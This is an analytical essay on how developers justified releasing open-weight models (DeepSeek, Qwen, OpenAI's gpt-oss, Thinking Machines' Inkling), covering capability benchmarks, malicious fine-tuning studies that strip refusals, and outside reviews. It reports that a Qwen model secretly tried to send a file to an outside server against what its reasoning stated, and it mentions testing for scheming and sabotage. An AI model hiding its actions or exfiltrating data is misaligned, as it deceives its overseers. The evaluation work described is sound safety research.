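The claim that open models trail the frontier has some support. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the December 2025 model, describes the gap between closed and open models as apparently widening, and CAISI had also found a gap. But DeepSeek also reports that V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5, and that an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, matches Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Whether a model trails the frontier depends on the task, since it can equal the best models in mathematics and still lag in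 software engineering. General benchmarks therefore don't show how far a model trails in planning a biological attack.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with V3, which anyone could already download, and with o1, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service.

| Test | V3 (open-weight, December 2024) | R1 (open-weight, January 2025) | o1 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
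| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces, share of human programmers beaten | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |

R1 added almost nothing over o1, but it roughly doubled V3's score in competition mathematics and beat V3 on every other test in the table. V3 is the better baseline for someone who wants a model that nobody monitors. None of these four tests measures a dangerous capability, and R1's gains may have been useless for causing harm. But a developer should have to show that the marginal risk was small when the improvement is that large. DeepSeek also released the training method and the smaller models, which made R1's way of reasoning available to people who could not run a model with 671 billion parameters.

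The argument from research is stronger. Guo and colleagues offered the smaller models to help researchers understand how long chains of reasoning work, and publication let other laboratories study R1 directly. Outside testers could also work on the weights without asking DeepSeek for permission. But a short delay would have preserved nearly all of these benefits. DeepSeek could have run its in-house safety questions first, added a test of dangerous capabilities, and published the same weights some weeks later.

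### V3.2 and the need to test a model that is probably harmless

DeepSeek did not repeat the *Nature* paper's safety reporting when it released V3.2. That week, Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the documentation for the new models did not mention any safety testing before deployment. Hashim allowed that DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them, but said that skipping them would be "extremely irresponsible".

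Hashim thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and there were few concrete examples of anyone using DeepSeek models to cause serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks. The objection was that leading American companies had warned that their own models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. Some later open-weight model will gain that ability. From the outside it will look like another release a few months behind the frontier, and the developer can learn that it is different only by testing it before publication. Hashim's example of finding out too late was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model found after release to be capable of generating child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

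One reply is that a developer behind the frontier can rely on the leading developers to warn it. If OpenAI or Anthropic finds that models at a certain level need extra safeguards, DeepSeek can start testing when its own models approach that level. This would save a smaller company a good deal of work, but it works only if general benchmarks are a good guide to dangerous capabilities and the follower acts on the warning. By December 2025, the leading developers had given such warnings, and DeepSeek was comparing V3.2 with GPT-5.

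Testing was also more relevant for V3.2 than it had been for R1 because of how DeepSeek trained it. V3.2 learned to act as an agent that uses tools in over 1,800 simulated environments, and such work is much closer to what a cyberattack requires than answering questions is. DeepSeek combined this with training on human preferences for the standard model, but trained V3.2-Speciale only on reasoning data.

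Initial testing doesn't have to be expensive. A model that fails easy hacking exercises and basic questions about laboratory troubleshooting needs no uplift study, and a developer can publish those failures in a few paragraphs. Publishing them matters because a private test, however good, gives nobody outside DeepSeek a reason to trust the release. Hashim feared that silence would also strengthen the case for denying China advanced chips and give American companies an excuse to cut corners. DeepSeek did not publish rules for releasing weights until December 2026, after V4, which NIST described as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

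### Qwen: many releases, and outside tests of other things

Alibaba has published far more models than DeepSeek, but for most of this period it kept its largest ones closed. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that in September 2025 Alibaba kept the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max closed and released a smaller open model that handles images and text. The next year, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, it kept the top Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models closed and released two smaller Qwen3.6 models openly. The safety argument that open models trail the frontier was most plausible while Alibaba held back its best model, because its open models then trailed even that one.

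Qwen3.8-Max departed from this pattern in August 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as R1. Alibaba (2026) announced it as the most powerful Qwen model to date, reported that it ranked fifth on one public leaderboard for text and second on another for images, and promised to release the weights the following week. Those leaderboards measure which answers people prefer, so a high rank can be evidence that a model is good but cannot support an inability argument.

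Alibaba also released its first safety filter, Qwen3Guard, as a separate model in the same week as Qwen3-Max, according to McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max*. Like Meta's Llama Guard, it works only for people who choose to install it.

Outsiders have tested Qwen models mainly for censorship, insecure code and unexpected behaviour. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two studies from October 2026. Interpretic AI put political questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and counted the censored answers. Hirundo found that how secure Qwen3-Coder's code was depended on which client the developer's instructions named. Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen models, which gives them an interest in finding faults. By the start of November, nobody appeared to have replicated either result.

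On 31 October, less than three months after Alibaba announced the Qwen3.8 flagship, Interpretic AI went on to publish a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed. The company wanted to give users franker answers about politics, but a third party can remove refusals to help with weapons and share the result in the same way.

In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, reported that the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test. The model's written reasoning had indicated that it would not do this, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Radar Digital's *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (2026) adds that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 evaluations, that the isolated test environment blocked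 the connection, and that the cause was unknown. Such a rare event, reported by a competitor, is weak evidence of a deliberate back door. Open weights also make this danger easier to handle, because a company running the model on its own machines can cut off the network, as Cohere had done, although it has no comparable way to stop a stranger from using the same weights to prepare an attack.

The comparison in the R1 paper is slightly more informative about misuse. Qwen2.5 72B gave fewer unsafe answers than R1 did on its own, both to direct questions and under jailbreaks. But this again measures willingness to answer, not ability. OpenAI, rather than either model's developer, compared the abilities of R1 and Qwen3 with those of a new release, gpt-oss.

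### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 and did not publish the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company announced at launch that it had removed training data aimed at improving the model's attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba also told Reuters that its internal evaluations had found no evidence that Qwen4-Max could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

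Alibaba does not seem to have presented the closed weights as another safety precaution. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch post, notes that Alibaba did not mention releasing the Max weights and promised only to open smaller Qwen4 models. Radar Digital reports the closed weights and the safety measures without connecting them.

Alibaba's safety claims would, if anything, have supported releasing the weights. A finding of no significant uplift is an inability argument, which holds up better after release than other kinds of safety argument. Alibaba could also have argued that release would add little marginal risk, because other models beat Qwen4-Max on 12 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, while Kimi K3.1, an open-weight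 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 67.2.

Commercial reasons explain the decision better. Alibaba usually kept its flagship closed, and Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights it had released. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued in spring 2026 that Chinese laboratories were closing their best models because they needed to make money. Digital Today reported that when Alibaba closed Qwen3.5-Omni that spring, its cloud division pointed to low download figures for the series. Safety may still have played a part in the decision on Qwen4-Max, but Alibaba has not supplied the evidence needed to cite it as a case of a developer withholding weights because of danger.

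The uplift claim is hard to assess because Reuters did not verify it, and readers would need the number of participants, the tasks and the baseline to judge it. Removing attack data is the more useful measure for a future open release, since part of its effect remains after the weights are published. Alibaba has applied it to a model whose users it can already monitor, but it would matter more in the smaller Qwen4 models, for which the company has set no release date.

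## gpt-oss: OpenAI's attempt to measure the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. OpenAI had long offered its leading models only as hosted services. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that "it's been a long time" since the company's last open model (Fortune, 2025).

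OpenAI went further in testing gpt-oss than Meta had with Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek with R1. Before publishing the weights, it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biology and hacking to estimate how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the case for release, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind that case.

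### An argument in three steps

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability in one of them if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, that means giving novices enough help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known biological threats.

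The case for releasing gpt-oss has three steps. First, the model as released stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability in all three categories. Second, a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm also stayed below High in biology and chemistry and in cyberattack. Third, other developers had already published open-weight models of similar ability in biology. The first two steps are inability arguments, and the third is a marginal-risk argument.

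For biology and cyberattack, the second step makes the first redundant, because a serious attacker would use the more capable version. The first step matters on its own only for self-improvement, where High capability would mean that the model helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer working as their assistant. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune for self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from that level and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks.

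OpenAI also reported that gpt-oss-120b resisted known jailbreaks about as well as its hosted o4-mini model, giving safe responses in roughly 98% to 99% of tests. Similar results made up much of the published safety evidence for Llama 2 and R1. The gpt-oss results add almost nothing to the argument for releasing the model, because Wallace and colleagues were able to train it to refuse close to 0% of unsafe requests while keeping its general abilities.

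OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability. OpenAI does not say in the model card what it would have done if the second and third steps had supported different decisions, for example if the fine-tuned model had reached High but an equally dangerous model was already free to download.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

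Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning (training that rewards the outputs the trainer wants), the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch.

That last assumption is more about expertise than money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum, but this excludes failed experiments and the staff who know how to make such a run work. The assumption is reasonable for judging this release, since anyone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

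The researchers fine-tuned the model in two ways, a procedure OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. In *anti-refusal training*, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. In *domain-specific training*, they also tried to make it better at a dangerous subject, using specialist data and practice with a web browser for biology, and hacking exercises for cyberattacks. OpenAI published only an outline of the method and did not release the modified models.

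OpenAI used the reinforcement-learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. The hacking set covered cryptography puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by having a model delegate work to subordinate agents. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Each omission means a determined attacker might get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

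METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and pointed out another case outside the assumed threat. A biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. Someone with bad intentions could then build on it without needing a large budget.

### Biology: above the experts in writing, below them in the laboratory

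Wallace and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on four main biology tests. One requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another is a multiple-choice test of *tacit knowledge*, which people usually pick up by working in a field. In ProtocolQA, the model gets a published laboratory procedure with an error in it and a description of the failed result, and must say how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

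| Test | Expert scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against OpenAI o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Above the first, below the second | One point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
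| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

o3 was a hosted OpenAI reasoning model, and the researchers used a version of it without refusals. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking were the leading open-weight rivals. The study and the model card differ slightly on tacit knowledge, where the card puts o3 first. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the release version, which may account for the difference.

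The fine-tuned model could write about dangerous biology better than the experts in OpenAI's comparison, but it was worse at working out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had added training material on that skill. This supports the inability argument, because a novice with a good written plan still has to work out why experiments fail. OpenAI added that a text-only model is less useful in laboratories, where much of the evidence is visual. That point is weaker, since the user could describe what they see or have another model do it.

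Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. OpenAI had already trained the released model to use a browser, and other researchers had removed refusals from open-weight models cheaply. The size of the attacker's budget is therefore less reassuring, because an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably have obtained much of the same gain.

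OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological knowledge during the original training. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material and cut several other biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues gave anti-refusal training to both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The researchers concluded that the reduction had not brought an easy safety gain, and suggested that attackers might also gain little from restoring such data. The second inference is weaker, because the data OpenAI only thinned out may matter less than the hazardous documents it removed.

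### How thin the biology margin was

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below High too. This reasoning is sound, but how much reassurance it gives depends on how far below High o3 was, and METR described o3 as close to the threshold.

METR noted that o3 had scored above expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all except ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA results therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as High, and METR focused several of its recommendations on that test. One problem was that an earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models did. OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

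OpenAI's outside reviewers also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. That would have removed this obstacle, but OpenAI refused, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI was probably right, since finding errors in a procedure is closer to what stops novices than answering written questions. But much depended on this one benchmark of 108 questions, because without it o3 would have been above the expert baselines on every remaining test from the original four.

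Whether a model has beaten the experts depends on which expert score it is compared with. On tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score, which is based on their most common answers. METR's count of three out of four presumably uses the lower figure. For ProtocolQA, the model card describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile. The choice of score would not have changed the ProtocolQA result, because all the models also scored below the median expert's 42%, but it could determine whether a slightly better model counts as dangerous.

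TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added in response to the reviewers, made the case less dependent on ProtocolQA. o3 was below the expert threshold on this test as well. The test's procedures are not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. But the test is small. OpenAI compared models with 12 experts on 52 questions, so the threshold of 36.4%, set at the experts' 80th percentile, is roughly the third-best expert's score. A model's score of 30% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, enough to include the threshold. The test is useful evidence that the models lacked practical skill, but it could not establish a wide safety margin.

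On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model that carries out tasks for users and that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues wrote that this made it especially important to assess gpt-oss's biological abilities. OpenAI could put safeguards around ChatGPT Agent, but for the same danger in gpt-oss it relied entirely on its finding that the model had not yet reached that level.

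### Hacking: a much clearer failure

The evidence that the model lacked dangerous capabilities was considerably stronger for cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues used *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a specially prepared system to retrieve hidden text. They trained the model on 264 of these exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model counted as solving an exercise if it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Fine-tuning raised its score by less than the margin of error. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

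The researchers then tested the models on five emulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The model had to chain several steps, for example exploiting a flaw in an online shop, finding login details and moving on to another machine. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. Wallace and colleagues report some success when they gave models a rough plan, but the model card, which covers the release version, reports none even with such a plan.

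OpenAI had no human scores for these exercises but expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all five networks and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. Because the networks were simpler than a real company's, the models' scores of 0% are strong evidence that they could not carry out a real attack unaided. The tests did not measure whether a model would speed up a skilled person's work.

The researchers also looked into why fine-tuning helped so little. gpt-oss already never refused a question in the cyber tests, so anti-refusal training could not raise its score. The fine-tuned model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts, and it found something by browsing that helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent. The model wasted time on slow commands, handled its tools badly, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. None of the other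 methods the researchers tried, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, improved the score by more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues extended the curve of success against number of attempts and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. The estimate lies well beyond the measured range, so the exact number means little. They accept that a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders. The inability argument is therefore weaker for finding flaws offline than for breaking into a guarded system.

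### What the open-weight rivals could already do

OpenAI's third step applies only to biology. For cyberattacks, the study compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with any other open-weight model, so it cannot show whether gpt-oss gave hackers more than they could already download. OpenAI needed that comparison less because the models had failed the cyberattack tests so clearly.

In biology, the baseline changed while OpenAI was testing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after Alibaba and Moonshot released them. It relied on these two newer models to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI would have had a weaker marginal-risk argument for the same model with the same test scores.

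The outside evidence covers only the older rival, R1-0528. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped OpenAI run four of its tests, on knowledge of dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and expertise that few biologists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual red-teaming and longer design tasks, also placed gpt-oss above R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

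SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI itself compared those two models with the fine-tuned gpt-oss and reported that they were competitive with it. The most important evidence for the third step therefore came from the developer that wanted to release the model.

The rivals also had a handicap. OpenAI compared a gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned for biology with rivals that it had not fine-tuned at all. This makes gpt-oss appear to add more than it did:

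measured lead = lead over a fine-tuned rival + what fine-tuning would have added to the rival

Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals can overstate how much its release helps an attacker. Suppose gpt-oss scores 40% on a test after fine-tuning and an untuned rival scores 36%. If the same training would have raised the rival to 39%, an attacker who could carry out that training gains only one point from the release, not four. In the SecureBio comparison, R1-0528 had a browser but no harmful fine-tuning, so the gap of 3 to 5 points probably overstates the difference. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the other models could do in the worst case, because they lacked the capacity to repeat the procedure on every model.

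This error makes the marginal-risk argument more conservative, because OpenAI concluded that the increment was small even though the comparison exaggerated it. But the study may have understated the overall danger, because if fine-tuning would improve R1 or Kimi K2 as much as it improved gpt-oss, the models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss significantly outperformed the open-weight rivals even before the harmful fine-tuning, so the rivals' handicaps do not explain every result. Its browser may have contributed, but this was also the test closest to hands-on laboratory work. gpt-oss was therefore better than existing open models at a skill that OpenAI was relying on all models to lack. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability.

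Test scores also don't reflect what it costs to run or retrain a model. Few people have the equipment to run R1, let alone retrain it, whereas gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip. Wallace and colleagues note that models with similar scores could pose different risks if one is easier to fine-tune and run, but they did not measure this. The difference may not matter to an attacker with a seven-figure budget. An attacker with less money might be able to modify gpt-oss but not R1, and in that case gpt-oss should be compared with smaller and weaker models.

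OpenAI states its conclusion in two ways that are not equivalent. According to the opening of the model card, on most tests at least one existing open model comes close to matching the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The study makes the weaker claim that an open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing, and it reports that the fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open-weight model. This weaker claim fits the results better. The researchers judge the marginal risk small but warn that a series of releases that each add a little risk could still reach a dangerous level.

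The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The conference version replaces this with a slightly bolder conclusion, that the results led the researchers to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The experiments measured the model's ability on tests, but harm also depends on who uses the model and what other obstacles they face.

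### METR's review and the unpublished thresholds

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. They received a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini. They could also question the researchers for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

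According to METR, OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could implement within 14 business days, about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Its participation is evidence that the method received serious outside criticism, but it is not an endorsement of the release.

METR made 17 of the recommendations. It writes that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The ninth may be one that METR classed as only partially addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on drawing out capabilities but only two of six on additional tests. OpenAI was therefore more willing to improve the fine-tuning than to broaden the tests used to evaluate it, although in biology the narrow range of tests was the more serious weakness.

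The changes improved the study. OpenAI added training data on laboratory errors, created TroubleshootingBench, tested whether more attempts or more computing would help, and separated refusals from failures due to inability. It declined to use more elaborate ways of running the model on all the tests because it expected little gain. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented.

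The sixth was about the meaning of High. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed, and for the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" in which it considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published study, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning or how it had registered them.

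OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using judgement. A model can pass one test for uninteresting reasons, and a rigid rule might classify it wrongly in either direction. If OpenAI did fix thresholds in advance, that would also have kept it from moving them after seeing the results, but nobody outside the company can check that it did. The second step of the release argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High, and readers cannot tell how far below without the thresholds. OpenAI showed that the model was somewhat weaker than o3 but did not document a safety margin.

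METR suggested publishing fixed thresholds, or at least sharing them with the public or outside reviewers before each round of testing. This would have taken OpenAI little effort. It matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because criticism of a threshold after the weights are public can only influence the next release.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit. Its discussion of the thresholds had mentioned differences between the draft and the published study, and METR removed the reference because OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential.

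### How others received the release

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thought that releasing open weights was dangerous in itself, but he praised OpenAI's testing in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He called the model card unique because OpenAI had at least considered what would happen when someone fine-tuned the model for harm. "The historical way to deal with these challenges is to ignore them," he wrote. He complained that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly consider this and at best gave their models a quick test as released. He also thought that OpenAI had been right to stop publishing weights and had "caved under various pressures" by starting again.

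His comparison with Meta and DeepSeek is fair for the releases up to that point. But Meta's uplift studies for Llama 3.1 involved human participants, whereas OpenAI inferred what a novice could achieve from the model's answers to test questions. Because the definition of High in biology concerns help to novices, a study of novices using the fine-tuned version would have tested it more directly.

Others doubted that gpt-oss was as capable as its scores implied. A reader commenting on *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* said it had the narrow skills needed to match o4-mini on the usual benchmarks, but was far weaker elsewhere and poor at recognizing gaps in its knowledge. The model card gives this some support. On a test of short factual questions without browsing, gpt-oss-120b answered 17% correctly and 78% incorrectly, compared with 23% and 75% for o4-mini. If the commenter was right,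 gpt-oss was probably less dangerous than its biology scores suggest, since a novice would have trouble telling its good advice from its fabrications. Benchmark scores, which make up most of OpenAI's case, would also be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice.

OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models based on gpt-oss for classifying content according to a developer's rules. In *How Safe Are gpt-oss-safeguard Models*, the networking and security company Cisco tested them in conversations, a use OpenAI had not intended. Cisco argued that anyone could deploy them as chatbots or remove their refusals, whatever OpenAI recommended. That is true of every open-weight model, and the tests mainly measured whether the models would answer, not whether they could do anything dangerous that gpt-oss could not.

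OpenAI does not seem to have followed gpt-oss with a stronger general-purpose open model. In a 2026 thread on the company's forum, *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a user proposed a successor that would learn from GPT-5.5. OpenAI's list of its releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026 includes several hosted models but no open-weight models.

A successor to gpt-oss would need different evidence that it was safe to release. Wallace and colleagues expected that if AI progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and that developers would then need new methods, such as making models resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In August 2025, none of the OpenAI models in the study could break into an easy practice network without hints. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's hosted Astra model had reached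 Critical capability in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

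## Inkling: comparison with existing open models, and why its maker called that insufficient

Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. The company previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, the same day but held back its weights for further testing (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), then published them on 30 July. Both models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

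A day later, Thinking Machines explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Neither model was among the most capable available, so the company had mainly asked whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and had concluded that this was unlikely. This marginal-risk argument uses the right baseline when considering an attacker who wants an unmonitored model. The company did not say how large an increase in risk would count as material.

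### Behind other open models on general ability

At launch, Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and promoted it as a good base for customers to adapt (*Inkling*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares it with five open-weight models (Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three hosted ones, and the scores support that modest description.

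| Test | Inkling | Best open-weight rival | Best hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only: hard academic questions | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM-5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-bench Pro: repairing real software | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM-5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: work at a command line | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM-5.2) | 89.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| MMMU Pro: questions about images | 73.5% | 79.0% (Kimi K2.6) | 84.2% (Claude Fable 5) |
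| VoiceBench: spoken requests | 91.4% | No score given | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| FORTRESS: resisting adversarial requests | 78.0% | 77.6% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 96.0% (Claude Fable 5) |

At least one of the five open models beat Inkling on each of the 18 ability tests that used text or images. DeepSeek could not have argued that open models already outperformed R1, because R1 clearly beat its open predecessor. None of the 18 tests measures a dangerous capability, but Terminal-Bench tasks are fairly similar to a hacking agent's work, and Inkling scored 19 percentage points lower on that test than a model anyone could already download.

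The comparison leaves out how one open release contributes to the next. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. The release of Kimi K2.5 therefore helped another company build a model that seemed to add little when compared with existing models, including Kimi K2.5 itself. Moonshot would have had to count that effect when it assessed Kimi K2.5, and it is hard to see how the company could have predicted it.

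Inkling led the open models on FORTRESS, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026), a translated Chinese commentary, originally ran under a headline that presented Inkling as safer and more trustworthy than GLM-5.2. Inkling led GLM-5.2 by about seven points on FORTRESS but by only 0.1 points on StrongREJECT, another refusal test. Every model in the comparison scored at least 98% on StrongREJECT, so that test is saturated. As with Llama 2 and R1, refusal scores help little in judging the danger of publishing the model.

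### Internal tests, outside testers and a fine-tuning study

Thinking Machines collected three kinds of evidence about harm.

Thinking Machines' own staff tested the models' knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested how the models handled direct requests for harmful content, attempts to misuse them as agents, and harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. The company reported that the results in every group of tests were "in line with other open-weight models". That could mean slightly more or slightly less capable than rival models, and readers would need the scores to know which.

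Four organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, looked for violations of the company's own rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety research group, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and cyberattack.
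- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

This testing covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's outside review of gpt-oss did, and the testers worked on the model itself, whereas METR had reviewed only OpenAI's method. But only FAR.AI's work bears directly on whether the weights would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The company did not link to a report from any of the four when it named them, so the public has only the company's account of their findings.

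The third kind of evidence was a fine-tuning study of worst-case ability, for which Thinking Machines credited OpenAI's framework. In the model card, the company describes "refusal-suppressed variants", which are versions of Inkling altered to stop refusing requests. OpenAI had done this with gpt-oss and then trained the model to get better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines does not describe any training to improve Inkling's abilities in those areas.

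The omission may matter less than it seems, since OpenAI gained little from such training with gpt-oss. But gpt-oss is a much smaller model, and Thinking Machines was unusually well placed to run the harder experiment because its main product, Tinker, is a fine-tuning service.

### What the company did not disclose

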